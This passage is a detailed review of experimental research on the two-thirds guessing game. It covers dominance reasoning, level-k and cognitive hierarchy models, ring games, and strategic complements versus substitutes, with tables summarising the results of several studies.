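Rydval and colleagues simplified the game so that a player could list every outcome in a few lines. In their simplest version, two players each choose 0 or 1 and the multiplier is one half. If one chooses 0 and the other 1, the average is 0.5 and the target is 0.25, so 0 wins. If both choose the same number, they split the prize. Choosing 0 strictly dominates choosing 1, because there is no higher number for 1 to beat. A second version adds the number 2, which makes the dominance weak again. In a third version, three players choose 0 or 1, and 0 is again strictly dominant.

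The researchers recruited 112 students in Prague with no formal training in game theory. Each student made a single choice in one of the three games and wrote down their complete reasoning. In each session, the winner in one randomly chosen pair or trio received 1,500 koruna, which had a purchasing power of about $117. The researchers removed the students' stated choices from the explanations, which two examiners trained in game theory then sorted.

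| Game | Students | Chose zero | Expected by chance | Clearly reasoned by dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two players, 0 or 1 | 28 | 57% | 50% | 25% |
| Two players, 0, 1 or 2 | 41 | 39% | 33% | 12% |
| Three players, 0 or 1 | 43 | 70% | 50% | 42% |
| All | 112 | 55% | 44% | 27% |

Up to 36 per cent of the students reasoned by dominance, counting borderline cases. The examiners judged the reasoning of 59 per cent to be wrong, or 64 per cent counting borderline cases. The differences between the games are harder to interpret because different students played each one and the groups were small.

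Seventeen of the 66 students who reasoned wrongly still chose zero. A correct choice is therefore weak evidence of understanding when players have only two or three numbers to choose from. In the original game, with guesses from 0 to 100, few people would choose zero by accident, so the 10 per cent who chose it probably include fewer lucky players.

Most students expected other people to choose as they did. Of the 49 who reasoned wrongly and chose a number above zero, 46 expected the others to choose similarly. Of the 30 who clearly reasoned by dominance, 27 expected the others to choose zero, although 45 per cent of all the students did not choose zero. Their optimism did not hurt them here, but in a large group it would have led them to guess too low, as it did many of the newspaper readers who found the equilibrium.

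Rydval and colleagues also tested the students' abilities and attitudes. Students were more likely to reason soundly if they had better working memory, enjoyed demanding mental tasks or tended to think before acting. An increase of one standard deviation in any of these measures was associated with a rise of more than 10 percentage points in that likelihood.

### Playing against oneself

The game can be played without an opponent. In the one-player guessing game, each person chooses two numbers from 0 to 100, and the target is two thirds of the average of the two. Each number earns one euro minus five cents for every point by which it misses the target, and the total cannot fall below zero. *A diagnosis on the relationship between equilibrium play, stated beliefs, and best responses* (Bosch-Rosa and Meissner, 2017) describes an experiment in which 80 students in Berlin played this game.

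A single prize for the closest number would make this task pointless, since one of the player's own numbers would always win. Instead, she is paid according to how close each number is to the target, and she earns the full two euros only if both numbers equal it. The two numbers must therefore be the same. Since two equal positive numbers are always 50% larger than their target, she can earn the full amount only by choosing zero twice. If she chooses 33 twice, for example, the target is 22, each number misses by 11, and she earns 90 cents.

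Twenty-five of the 80 students (31 per cent) chose two zeros. This is a strict test of understanding, because choosing 1 twice costs only about three cents. If choosing two numbers below 2 also counts as understanding, the figure rises to 37.5 per cent. Even by that looser standard, more than 60 per cent failed a task in which they had no other players to consider.

Grosskopf and Nagel suggested two reasons why players do badly in pairs. Players may not realise how much they influence the target, or they may be looking for a fixed point, a number that is the best response to itself. Bosch-Rosa and Meissner argue that neither reason can explain their own results, because a person who chooses both numbers obviously controls the target, and looking for a fixed point is the way to solve the task.

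The same students then played a two-player game, again with payment based on distance from the target. Under this rule, a player does best to guess half of what she expects her opponent to guess, so zero is no longer dominant and beliefs about the other person matter again. The payment rule seems to matter much less to players than to the theory. Nagel, Bühren and Frank (2017), in *Inspired and inspiring*, tried the two-player game with both kinds of payment and found no significant difference in guesses. If most people understood that zero cannot lose when there is a single prize, they should have guessed lower in that version.

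Of the 25 students who had solved the one-player task, 24 guessed zero against an opponent. Among the others, those who had earned more in the one-player task tended to guess lower. The average guess over all 80 was 13.5 and the median was 2. Another 80 students played the two-player game without doing the one-player task first, and their average guess was 27.8 and their median 26. The one-player task gave no feedback, so the first group must have learned something from thinking about it, or expected their opponents to have done so.

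The researchers measured what students expected others to guess by giving each student 19 tokens, one for every other person in the session, to distribute over ranges of guesses. Each token that matched an actual guess earned the student ten cents. Students who had solved the one-player task placed more tokens correctly, and their own guesses were closer to the best response to their stated beliefs. A student's beliefs about others may therefore be wrong partly because she has misunderstood the game.

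The experiment cannot establish that understanding causes better beliefs, because more able or more careful students might do well at both. The students who solved the task also expected others to guess low, and in these sessions many people did. Their expectations might have been less accurate with a less experienced group. They also did not earn significantly more than the rest. The best reply to the average guess of 13.5 was about 7, so their guesses of zero were too low.

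### Misread instructions or poor reasoning

One objection to all these experiments is that players may have misread the instructions. If a player believes that the guess closest to the average wins, we can't judge her ability to reason from her choice. Forgetting the multiplier has an especially large effect with two players, because the target in the game she thinks she is playing is the midpoint of the two guesses. Both guesses are equally close to it, so the players would share the prize whatever they chose.

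Some students in Prague did make this mistake. Nearly a quarter of those who reasoned wrongly left the multiplier out, although the experimenter had read the instructions aloud, stressed the one half and allowed practically unlimited time for questions. Nearly half of them gave reasons that have no bearing on who wins. For example, some expected the other player to choose 1 and chose 1 too, to split the prize, and others just liked the number. Rydval and colleagues think these students may also have ignored the multiplier. But at most three students seem to have misunderstood whom they were playing against.

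The researchers asked another 64 students to fill in the payoffs for all four combinations of choices in the simplest game before they decided. Half of these students then reasoned by dominance, compared with a quarter in the original sessions, and the share who chose 1 fell from 43 to 31 per cent.

The unsuccessful students all listed the four combinations correctly, but all except two got the payoffs wrong. About a third divided the prize equally in every case, as if there were no multiplier. Another third gave the prize to the higher number, and the rest wrote down amounts that made little sense. Only one of the students who reasoned by dominance got the payoffs wrong. Of the 33 students who had the right payoffs, at least 31 chose zero. The researchers sorted the reasoning themselves this time, but the payoffs that students wrote down need little interpretation.

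People who know what each choice will earn them therefore rarely reject the better one. Rydval and colleagues also cite a 2006 experiment by Bone, Hey and Suckling, in which only 5 per cent of 152 people chose the worse of two sets of payoffs when they could compare them directly. Only about a third had noticed the comparison one decision earlier, when they had to look ahead to see it. The difficulty in the guessing game seems to lie in working out from the rules who would win, before a player compares any strategies.

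The players' mistake went beyond misreading the instructions. Most of the students who failed had the rules in front of them and could have checked the simplest case by averaging 0 and 1 and halving the result. In their later sessions, Grosskopf and Nagel explained exactly how to calculate the target, but this made no difference to the guesses. The comparison is imperfect because they also raised the prize and recruited somewhat different students. Still, it is hard to believe that nearly two thirds of the professionals at their conference sessions misread the rule.

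Chou and colleagues are still right that experimenters should not treat a positive guess as a considered strategic decision. A player who thinks the higher number wins may be reasoning well about the wrong game. Experimenters can screen out such players with a test beforehand, but the remaining group is more capable. Miguel Costa-Gomes and Vincent Crawford dismissed about 20 per cent of their participants for failing such a test before attributing many departures from equilibrium in their guessing games to mistaken beliefs about others.

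### How far this explains high guesses in large groups

Someone who cannot find zero when other people's rationality is irrelevant is unlikely to have found it in a large group and then rejected it because they doubted the other players. The share of people who solve the simpler versions is therefore a rough upper limit on how many high guesses could come from such doubt alone. Among students, that share was 10 per cent in pairs, 27 to 36 per cent in the Prague games and 31 to 37.5 per cent in the one-player task.

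The figure of 10 per cent is probably too low for this purpose. A student who overlooks her own effect on the target makes a serious error against one opponent but hardly any error in a group of 18, where she might still understand how repeated multiplication by two thirds leads to zero. The one-player task is a better guide because it requires that reasoning and makes her influence on the target obvious.

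On that basis, roughly two thirds of students without training in game theory would probably fail to choose zero even if they trusted everyone else to be rational. At most about a third could have worked out the answer and guessed higher only because they doubted the others' rationality. The proportions differ among people who already know the argument, such as the *Spektrum* readers who described the whole chain of reasoning and then submitted a positive number.

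These are proportions of people and do not divide any single guess into parts. A student who has never considered guessing zero may still guess 33 because she expects the others to average 50.

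## Whether players stop at their own limit or at their doubts about others

Suppose Ann guesses 33 in a large group. She may have multiplied 50 by two thirds without noticing that the others could do the same. Or she may have followed the argument to zero, doubted that many others had, and chosen 33 because she expects them to average 50. Economists call this an identification problem because two different causes lead to the same choice, and collecting more guesses under the same conditions does not help to tell them apart.

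A guess therefore gives only a minimum for how many steps a player can reason. Chen, Fong and Lin (2023) explain in *Measuring Higher-Order Rationality with Belief Control* that someone who can take many steps will act like a person who can take only two if she believes that her opponents take one. The usual models do not separate the two cases, because in all of them a player believes that the others reason less deeply than she does (Halevy, Hoelzemann and Kneeland 2022).

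The two explanations predict different guesses when the opponents change. If Ann learns that she faces experts, she should guess lower if only her doubts about others kept her at 33, but not if 33 is as far as she can reason. Against opponents who guess at random, she should choose about 33 however clever she is.

### Undergraduates against PhD students and computers

Agranov, Potamites and colleagues (2012), in *Beliefs and endogenous cognitive levels*, tested these predictions with 329 undergraduates, who played in groups of eight for $10. Some faced seven fellow undergraduates. Others faced seven economics PhD students trained in such games, who had played among themselves a few days earlier. A third set faced seven computers that they knew would pick numbers from 0 to 100 at random.

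| Opponents | Students | Average guess | Median guess | Guesses from 30 to 37 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undergraduates | 91 | 35.1 | 33 | 25% |
| PhD students | 99 | 28.6 | 27 | 20% |
| Random computers | 85 | 34.3 | 33 | 49% |

The averages against undergraduates and computers are almost equal, but the guesses were distributed differently. The best response to seven random computers is 31.8, and about half the students guessed close to it, twice as many as against other undergraduates. Students who might have guessed 22 or 15 against people had good reason to guess higher against computers. Guesses against the PhD students were lower, and a tenth were below 1, while none were that low against undergraduates. This comparison is not conclusive, because a difference as large as that between the first two rows would arise by chance about 8 times in 100.

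The other half of the students who faced computers missed the answer. They could have found it without judging anyone's rationality, so doubts about their opponents cannot explain their guesses.

Agranov and colleagues then asked 54 more students for eight guesses each, one for every mix of opponents from seven computers to seven PhD students. This showed how each student responded as the opponents became more sophisticated. As PhD students replaced computers, 23 students never raised their guesses and lowered them at least once. The guesses of another 24 rose and fell without any pattern. The table gives the average guesses of these two groups for five of the eight mixes.

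| Computers | PhD students | Students whose guesses fell | Students with no pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0 | 34.3 | 46.4 |
| 5 | 2 | 29.1 | 42.6 |
| 3 | 4 | 23.8 | 45.3 |
| 1 | 6 | 19.2 | 45.9 |
| 0 | 7 | 16.2 | 45.4 |

Of the remaining seven students, two raised their guesses and five each gave the same number every time, with an average of 31.6 across the five. Those five most closely resemble a player who can take one step of reasoning and no more. More than three quarters of the students with no pattern changed direction at least six times in eight answers, so they were not staying near a favourite number either.

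The level-k model doesn't specify how a player responds to people more sophisticated than herself, so Agranov and colleagues assume that each undergraduate thinks the PhD students reason one level above her. Under this assumption, a student who guesses 22.2 against other undergraduates expects the PhD students to guess 14.8 and guesses 9.9 herself. That guess is two levels higher than her first, so the level she showed against undergraduates was not her limit.

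But the falling guesses do not prove that these students could take further steps of reasoning. A guess of 16.2 is the best response to an average of about 25. A student could reach it by supposing that PhD students guess about half as high as a random computer, and then taking a single step. The experiment is good evidence that beliefs about opponents can change a guess by 18 points, but weaker evidence about how many steps a student took to form those beliefs.

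### Guesses recorded while players think

A final guess also doesn't show what the player considered before choosing it. Agranov, Caplin and Tergiman (2015), in *Naive play and the process of choice in guessing games*, gave 60 students three minutes and a screen with buttons for the numbers from 1 to 100. Students could change their selection as often as they liked. The computer drew one second at random, and only the number selected at that second counted. A student therefore did best to pick a number quickly and change it as soon as she thought of a better one. The target was two thirds of the average guess of eight students who had already played, so it stayed fixed while she was thinking.

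Three students each arrived at a final guess of 33 in a different way. A third possible explanation for a guess of 33 is therefore that the player was not reasoning about the game at all.

Agranov and colleagues classified students as naive if they selected a number above 64, a weakly dominated choice, at least 40 seconds into the task. By this criterion, 47 per cent were naive. Only about a tenth of all students finished above 64, so the final guesses alone would not have identified most of this group. The naive students changed their number 51 times on average and kept changing it almost to the end. The others made about nine changes, and their guesses fell over the three minutes.

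Some of the naive students may only have been playing with the buttons, since each second had just a 1 in 180 chance of counting. The method also selects people who chose high numbers, which helps explain why their average over the three minutes was 51.6, close to the 50 assumed for level 0 in the level-k model. However, the recording does not seem to have changed final guesses, which averaged 36.7, against 36.4 for 62 students who had the same three minutes but were paid only for their last number.

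The students who were not naive lowered their guesses without any new information, as Weber's players did, so their early guesses were not at the limit of their ability. The level a researcher would assign them depends on when the guess is recorded.

### Thinking for as long as it seems worthwhile

If people can reason further with more time, something other than a fixed limit must determine when they stop. In *Endogenous Depth of Reasoning*, Alaoui and Penta (2014) propose that players act as if they weighed the effort of each further step against its benefit, and stop when another step no longer seems worth it. The effort depends on how sophisticated the player is, and the benefit depends on the game's payoffs.

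Her choice then depends on both this depth and her beliefs about her opponents. Suppose Ann's depth is three steps. If she thinks the others take one step, she takes two and guesses 22.2. If she learns that they take more steps, she can go down to 14.8 but no lower, because she has not worked out the fourth step. A larger prize may persuade her to work it out, but she will use it only if she expects the others to take at least three steps.

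Payoffs are useful for testing this account because a larger prize does not change which guess is best against a given average. If Ann's depth and her beliefs about the others stay fixed, doubling the prize should not change her guess. Alaoui and Penta varied both the payoffs and the opponents in a different game, which had two players. According to Chen and colleagues, players were told either whether their opponent studied humanities or mathematics or science, or whether the opponent had scored high or low on a comprehension test. Choices shifted systematically with the payoffs and the opponents. Higher stakes can also change what a player expects of her opponent, who has the same reason to think harder, so a response to payoffs does not come only from the player's own depth.

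If each step of reasoning is harder for less able players, people who do well on reasoning tests should reach higher levels. *Cognitive Ability, Character Skills, and Learning to Play Equilibrium* (Gill and Prowse, 2016) reports this pattern in a repeated guessing game. More able players chose numbers closer to equilibrium. Their average level also rose when their opponents were more able, while the average level of less able players did not change with their opponents' ability. We would expect this if the less able players were at their limit and the more able ones were adjusting to their opponents.

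Test scores are an indirect measure, though. In *Is Bounded Reasoning about Rationality Driven by Limited Ability?*, Friedenberg and Kneeland (2023) warn that separate measures of "ability" or "sophistication" can capture different concepts. A person with a high score might understand the rules better, calculate more accurately or make more effort, and any of these could lower her guess without her reasoning any further about other people.

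### Ring games

A low guess in the guessing game is compatible with any number of layers of belief in rationality. Kneeland (2015), in *Identifying Higher-Order Rationality*, used a set of games that separates these layers. The players form a ring, and each player's earnings depend only on her own choice and the next player's.

A small version has three players, Ann, Ben and Cara, who each choose A or B. Ann earns $10 if she makes the same choice as Ben, and nothing otherwise. Ben earns $10 if he makes the same choice as Cara. In the first game, Cara earns $10 for choosing A and $5 for choosing B, whatever Ann does. In the second game, the experimenter swaps Cara's two amounts and changes nothing else.

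Suppose one person plays both games from each of the three positions. In Cara's position, the player only has to be rational to choose A in the first game and B in the second. In Ben's position, her own earnings are the same in both games, so she has a reason to switch from A to B only if she expects Cara to switch. She will expect that if she believes Cara is rational. In Ann's position, she must believe that Ben is rational and that he believes Cara is.

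| Order of rationality | Choices as Cara | Choices as Ben | Choices as Ann |
|---|---|---|---|
| First: she is rational | A, then B | Same in both games | Same in both games |
| Second: she also believes the others are rational | A, then B | A, then B | Same in both games |
| Third: she also believes the others believe it | A, then B | A, then B | A, then B |

The entries "same in both games" rest on Kneeland's assumption that people do not respond to changes in payoffs that lie further along the ring than they reason. Without it, a first-order player in Ben's position could choose A once and B once for no particular reason, or because she changed her mind about Cara. Kneeland considers this assumption much weaker than those behind other designs. In particular, it does not require naive players to average 50.

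Kneeland's own games had four players with three actions each, which adds a fourth order of rationality. Each of 116 people made eight choices, one in each of the four positions in two games, with at least 90 seconds for each. They had new partners every time and saw no results until the end. The *Supplement to "Identifying Higher-Order Rationality"* (Kneeland, 2015) lists all their choices and the order assigned to each person.

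| Highest order shown | People | Share | Share at this order or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 6% | 100% |
| First | 27 | 23% | 94% |
| Second | 31 | 27% | 71% |
| Third | 25 | 22% | 44% |
| Fourth | 26 | 22% | 22% |

(The article reports 93 per cent, but the counts work out to 94.) These orders are much higher than the guessing game suggests. A level-3 guess requires the same layers of belief as third-order rationality, and at most a tenth of Nagel's students guessed at level 3 or beyond.

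The shares depend somewhat on how closely a person's choices must match an order. Seventy-nine people fitted their assigned order exactly, and another 30 were one choice away from it. Nine of those at the second order were also one choice away from the fourth. They had not switched in the second player's position, but they had in the first player's, even though the only payoffs that had changed were three places along the ring. Counting these nine at the fourth order instead would raise its share to 30 per cent.

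Ring games show where the layers of belief stop but not why. A second-order player may be unable to think about what Ben believes, or she may think about it and conclude that he does not trust Cara to be rational. Friedenberg, Kets and Kneeland re-examined the ring-game data and found that people's belief in rationality was more limited than their ability to reason about others. Some players were evidently thinking about opponents further along the ring without assuming that those opponents were rational. The nine people who responded to a change three places away could well be among them.

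### Asking players what they expect

A more direct approach is to ask people what they expect the others to do, as Bosch-Rosa and Meissner did with their tokens. If Ann guesses 33 but says she expects an average of 90, it would be a mistake to label her level-1.

In *Identifying Level-k Reasoning in Repeated Games*, Gill and Rosokha (2026) estimated players' levels from their choices and stated beliefs together, and they know of no earlier study that did so. Their subjects played the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect in every period. Defecting earns a player more in that period whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. After each period, the match had a 75% chance of continuing.

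The 394 students each played 25 matches. Before every match, they picked one of ten strategies, such as always defecting or copying the opponent's last move. In the first and last matches, they also stated how likely they thought others were to pick each strategy, and earned more for accurate answers. In this model, a level-1 player considers all ten strategies about equally likely and picks one that does well against that mix. A level-2 player expects others to choose as level-1 players would, and picks a strategy that does well against those choices.

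One student, for example, chose always to defect and was certain that others would too. Gill and Rosokha classified her as level 2. Her strategy alone would not have shown her level, because always defecting was also the best choice for a level-1 player under the same payoffs. Another student made the same choice but put half the probability on others always defecting and half on their using a strategy that punishes each defection twice, beliefs that fit neither level.

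People rarely match a model exactly, so the researchers had to decide how much error to allow. They chose the allowance at which the largest number of students fitted one level and not the other. It accepted choices and beliefs that reduced a student's payoff by up to about 11 or 12 per cent of the attainable amount.

| Choices and beliefs fit | First match | Last match |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 only | 14.7% | 7.6% |
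| Level 2 only | 20.1% | 32.7% |
| Both levels | 34.5% | 25.6% |
| Neither level | 30.7% | 34.1% |

Even with both kinds of data, the researchers could tell the two levels apart for only 35 to 40 per cent of students. Among these, students who scored one standard deviation higher on a test of abstract reasoning were 9 percentage points more likely to be at level 2. Students were also 22 percentage points more likely to be at level 2 in the last match than in the first.

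The link with ability suggests that players' own limits matter, and the rise in levels over 25 matches suggests that first-match levels were not fixed ceilings. But stated beliefs do not fully distinguish a player's own limit from her doubts about others. They show that a level-1 player expects others to choose without a plan. She may expect this because she has not thought about their reasoning, or because she has thought about it and thinks it is poor.

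### Whether a level carries over to other games

If a level measured a person's ability, someone at level 2 in one game should be at a similar level in the next. Georganas, Healy and Weber (2015) tested this in *On the Persistence of Strategic Sophistication*, using two-player guessing games and a family of undercutting games, in which players try to choose slightly less than their opponent. They found that players' levels persisted little from one family to the other. In an early version of the study, some players changed their choices when facing the person with the best score on a strategy quiz, but neither their own quiz scores nor their levels predicted which players would.

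In *Higher Orders of Rationality and the Structure of Games* (2020), Cerigioni, Germano and colleagues also compared the same people across games. They found a correlation of only 0.10 between people's levels in ring games and in the guessing game, and argue that the structure of a game can distort the order of rationality that researchers infer from it.

These findings are a serious objection to describing anyone as "a level-2 player". They do not rule out limits, because a person's limit can differ from game to game. In Alaoui and Penta's account, another step of reasoning may take little effort in a ring game, which displays every player's earnings in a table, and a lot in a guessing game, where players have to work them out. Random choices would also reduce the correlation. Agranov and colleagues suggest that the half of their students who responded without any pattern may help explain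 why levels are so unstable, since a person who picks numbers haphazardly will seem to have a different level each time.

Changing beliefs about others are another possible cause. Ann may trust people to read a table but not to multiply repeatedly by two thirds. To remove this source of variation, Chen and colleagues had students in Taiwan play ring games and two-player guessing games against computers the students knew to be fully rational. About 38 per cent of the students showed the same order of rationality in both games, 6 percentage points more than expected if their orders in the two games were unrelated. When the students played against choices that other people had made earlier, the share was no higher than expected by chance.

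Students' relative positions were steadier than their exact orders. If one student ranked above another in the first game against the computers, she was more than three times as likely to rank above him as below him in the second. So people do seem to have lasting differences in how well they reason strategically, but a single guess against human opponents measures those differences poorly.

### How much limits and doubts each explain

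The same experiment gives a rough estimate of how many students were held back by doubts about others. In its guessing games, 30 per cent of students reached the fourth order, the highest the researchers distinguished, when they faced rational computers, but only 16 per cent did when they faced earlier human choices. Doubts about other people can account for the difference of 14 percentage points. The 70 per cent who fell short against the computers knew that their opponent was rational, which suggests a limit of their own. The difference may overstate the role of doubts, because the students had to read a description of how the computers reasoned, which could have taught some of them the argument.

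Players who complete only some steps of the reasoning are more evenly divided between those who stop at their own limit and those who stop because they doubt others. Chen and colleagues report that Jin (2021) used ring games in which players move one after another, and found that ability limited about half of the second-order and third-order players. They also cite an experiment by Alaoui, Janezic and Penta (2020), in which explaining the equilibrium strategy raised players' levels. This suggests that some players had not already understood the equilibrium, since those who had understood and rejected it would have learned little from the explanation.

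Removing the limits on people's reasoning would not be enough to produce equilibrium play. Calford and Chakraborty studied a four-player game in which most people were rational to a high order and had accurate beliefs about what others would do, but the group reached equilibrium less than 5 per cent of the time. Most players' beliefs about others' behaviour did not fit their beliefs about what others believed.

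Players' own limits may have more to do with the guessing game than with reasoning about other people. Half of the students facing random computers failed to find the best response, but 94 per cent of Kneeland's players passed the test for first-order rationality when they could read their earnings from a table. Most people who miss zero in the two-thirds game therefore probably miss it because they have not worked out the game, as the two-player and one-player versions also suggest. Doubts about others mainly affect people who have worked out at least part of it. The 23 students whose guesses fell steadily guessed 34 against one set of opponents and 16 against another.

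## Changing the game while keeping the equilibrium

When some players are naive, even players who reason perfectly should guess above zero, often by more than the number of naive players would suggest. Suppose that in a large group a share *q* of the players guess 50, the usual level-0 guess. The rest are rational, know *q* and know one another to be rational. If each rational player guesses *x*, the average is 50*q* + (1 − *q*)*x*. Each of them wants to guess *p* times that average, which gives

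*x* = 50*pq* ÷ (1 − *p*(1 − *q*))

| Share guessing 50 | Rational players' guess, *p* = 2/3 | Average of all guesses |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8.3 | 12.5 |
| 25% | 16.7 | 25 |
| 50% | 25 | 37.5 |

In the first row, if the rational players start by considering zero, the naive players alone bring the average to 5 and the target to 3.3, so each rational player moves up to 3.3. Because rational players make up 90 per cent of the group, their move brings the average to 8 and the target to 5.3, so they all move up again. Each move is 0.6 times the one before, and the moves add up to 8.3. Only 3.3 of that is a direct response to the naive players, and the other 5 comes from rational players responding to one another.

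The effect depends heavily on the multiplier. If 10 per cent of players guess 50, the rational players should guess 4.5 when the multiplier is one half and 23.7 when it is 0.9.

Elimination still works among the rational players here, but it leads to a different number, 8.3. Whatever they guess, the target must lie between 3.3 and 63.3. If they all guess within that range, the target must lie between 5.3 and 41.3, and the range keeps narrowing around 8.3. This is consistent with the theorem on common belief in rationality, which does not cover players who know that some of the others are naive.

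The formula doesn't describe real groups in detail. It would give the 36.7 average from Nagel's student sessions if 48 per cent of the students had guessed 50 and the rest had been fully rational. But those rational students would all have guessed 24.5, whereas the actual guesses clustered around 33 and 22.

### Strategic complements and substitutes

The rational players amplify the naive players' error because choices in this game are strategic complements, which means a player should raise her guess if she expects the others to raise theirs. When a player should respond to higher choices by lowering her own, choices are strategic substitutes. Entering a market with limited room is an example, since each firm has less reason to enter if it expects more rivals.

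Gary Becker argued in 1962 that markets can be quite rational even when households are not. John Haltiwanger and Michael Waldman later showed that this depends on how sophisticated people respond to everyone else's mistakes. These people counteract the mistakes when actions are substitutes and follow them when actions are complements.

Hanaki, Koriyama and colleagues (2019), in *The strategic environment effect in beauty contest games*, compared the two cases using a pair of guessing games with the same equilibrium. Players chose whole numbers from 0 to 100, and each player's target depended on the average of the other players' guesses:

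- Complements: target = 20 + 2/3 × the others' average
- Substitutes: target = 100 − 2/3 × the others' average

In both games, the only equilibrium is for everyone to guess 60, which makes every target 60. Elimination also works equally fast in both. The target must lie between 20 and 86.7 with complements and between 33.3 and 100 with substitutes. If all players stay within those ranges, the target must lie between 33.3 and 77.8 in either game. Someone who relied on elimination alone would therefore expect the same behaviour in both.

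The prediction changes if some players are naive. The table shows the earlier calculation repeated for these two games, again with a large group in which some players guess 50.

| Share guessing 50 | Complements: rational guess | Complements: average | Substitutes: rational guess | Substitutes: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 58.3 | 57.5 | 60.4 | 59.4 |
| 25% | 56.7 | 55 | 61.1 | 58.3 |
| 50% | 55 | 52.5 | 62.5 | 56.3 |

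When guesses are complements, the rational players guess below the equilibrium of 60, as the naive players do, but when guesses are substitutes, they guess above 60 and offset part of the naive players' error. If a quarter of the players are naive, the average is 5 below the equilibrium with complements and 1.7 below it with substitutes.

The cognitive hierarchy model predicts that individual guesses will differ too. Suppose level-0 players average 50. A level-1 player then guesses 53.3 with complements and 66.7 with substitutes, which are equally far from 60. A level-2 player expects a mixture of these two levels. If players take two steps on average, she guesses 54.8 with complements, because both lower levels are below 60. She guesses 59.3 with substitutes, because one level is below 60 and the other above, so their errors nearly cancel. In the simple level-k model, by contrast, she expects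 only level-1 players and guesses 55.6 in both games. Level-k players are therefore equally far from 60 in the two games, but with substitutes they fall on both sides of it, which brings the group's average closer.

### The experiment with groups of two to sixteen

Hanaki and colleagues recruited 1,432 students at a French business school. Each student played both games once, in groups of the same size, and got no feedback in between. Half the sessions began with complements and half with substitutes. The closest guess won 8 euros, and the experimenters drew lots if players tied, so that nobody could gain by settling on an obvious number and sharing the prize. In some sessions the students did not know how large their group was.

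The next table shows how far guesses were from 60 on average. The middle columns use only the first game each student played. The last column compares each student's two guesses.

| Players in group | Complements | Substitutes | Extra distance with complements, same student |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 21.2 | 21.9 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 24.5 | 23.4 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 25.6 | 24.7 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 28.3 | 18.4 | 7.4 |
| 6 | 25.3 | 9.8 | 11.9 |
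| 8 | 23.4 | 9.2 | 9.9 |
| 16 | 25.3 | 12.6 | 11.0 |
| Unknown | 21.0 | 15.5 | 7.8 |

(The paper prints the same complements figure for six and sixteen players, possibly by mistake, but the last column shows a similar effect for both.)

The difference between the games is statistically significant with five or more players and when the group size is unknown. It comes almost entirely from the substitutes game, where guesses move much closer to 60 as groups grow. With complements, they stay about 25 away at every group size. Random whole-number guesses would miss 60 by 26 on average, so elimination predicts individual guesses very poorly in the complements game. The cognitive hierarchy model correctly predicts the direction of the difference but not its size. For a large group with complements, it predicts that players who take at least one step will guess only about 4 to 7 away from 60.

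With two players there should be no difference between the games, because the same player wins in both. Let *a* and *b* be the players' distances from 60, with a minus sign for guesses below it. With complements, the first player misses her target by *a* − 2*b*/3 and the second by *b* − 2*a*/3. We can compare the squares of these misses to see who wins. Both squares contain the term −4*ab*/3, which cancels, so the player closer to 60 wins. With substitutes the term is positive in both squares and cancels again, so the result is the same. A guess of 60 can therefore never lose in either game. The students still missed it by more than 20 on average, much as players in pairs overlook zero in the ordinary game.

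The results for three and four players are harder to explain. Sophisticated players can rely on other people's errors cancelling out only if there are enough other people. If the others guess at random, the average of two guesses is typically off from its expected value by about 20 points, the average of four by about 14, and the average of fifteen by about 7. This would explain a gradual change with group size, but not why the effect is nearly absent with four players and clear with five. When Hanaki and colleagues allowed for noisy choices, their model predicted a difference for every simulated group larger than two. They call the missing effect in groups of three and four a puzzle and suggest that people may think differently in very small groups. The difference became detectable at five players in this experiment, but there is no theoretical reason to expect the same threshold elsewhere.

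Individual guesses are closer to the equilibrium in the substitutes game. If players best-respond without error, the cognitive hierarchy model predicts this and level-k does not. But level-k with noisy choices also predicts it, so the experiment cannot distinguish between the two models.

The same contrast appears when people play repeatedly. Hanaki and colleagues cite experiments in which groups of six forecast a price that depended on their own forecasts. The price quickly settled at its equilibrium when higher forecasts lowered it, but when higher forecasts raised it, the price often swung widely, in patterns resembling bubbles and crashes. Later experiments with complements found large departures from equilibrium even in groups of more than 100.

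### Removing the limits of 0 and 100

Elimination starts from the limits of 0 and 100, which also give players their first estimate of 50. In *(De)-Anchoring Beliefs in Beauty Contest Games*, Benhabib, Duffy and Nagel (2019) removed these limits and let players choose any number, including negative ones. Each player received 100 points minus the square of the distance between her guess and the target, which was the multiplier times the average of the others' guesses.

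If guesses have no upper limit, everyone choosing zero is still the only equilibrium, but elimination cannot begin. There is no highest target, so no guess is dominated. Every guess is also rationalizable, because the chain of expectations that justifies it never reaches an upper limit.

Guesses were much closer to zero than in the ordinary game, even though elimination makes no prediction in this version and predicts exactly zero in the ordinary one. Forty students in Pittsburgh began with this version and a multiplier of two thirds. Their average guess was about 14, compared with 36.7 in Nagel's sessions. Fifty-five per cent of them guessed between 0 and 10, whereas fewer than 10 per cent of Nagel's students guessed 10 or less.

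This is probably because 50 no longer stands out. If any number is allowed, zero is the natural midpoint, and a player who starts there stays there however many times she multiplies by two thirds. The starting point did not shift completely, since nobody guessed below zero and almost half the students guessed above 10.

The comparison is imperfect because the older data come from a 1990s experiment with different students, a single prize and a target that included each player's own guess. Earlier studies suggest that the payment rule makes little difference. Benhabib and colleagues also left out guesses above 100 or below −100, which made up 1.4 per cent of all choices in their experiment. One omitted guess of 500 would have raised the average of forty people by about 12 points. The share of guesses between 0 and 10 is less sensitive to such outliers and shows the same large difference.

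Other parts of the experiment support the explanation. Another 80 students began with versions in which the target also included a private number for each player, drawn at random from a bell curve centred on zero. In one version the players saw their own numbers exactly, and in the other they received only a rough hint. When these students later played the plain game, their guesses were lower and less scattered than those of students who had begun with it. They had received no feedback, so they could not have learned this from results. Benhabib and colleagues think that the private numbers had established zero as a common reference point. Students who had started with the plain game, however, continued to guess erratically even after they received private numbers.

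The starting point helps only if it is close to the equilibrium. Guessing one's own number is an equilibrium when players see their private numbers exactly and those numbers average zero. Benhabib and colleagues cite another experiment in which the private numbers had a positive average, so guessing one's own number was no longer an equilibrium. Guesses in that experiment were far from equilibrium, and level-k again described them well.

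The students also played with negative multipliers, which turn their choices into substitutes. A player who expects a positive average should then guess a negative number, and vice versa. With positive multipliers, 96 per cent of guesses in the plain game were above zero, but with negative multipliers only 45 per cent were. Errors on the two sides of zero could therefore cancel out, as they do in the substitutes game with an equilibrium of 60.

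### Disclosing private information step by step

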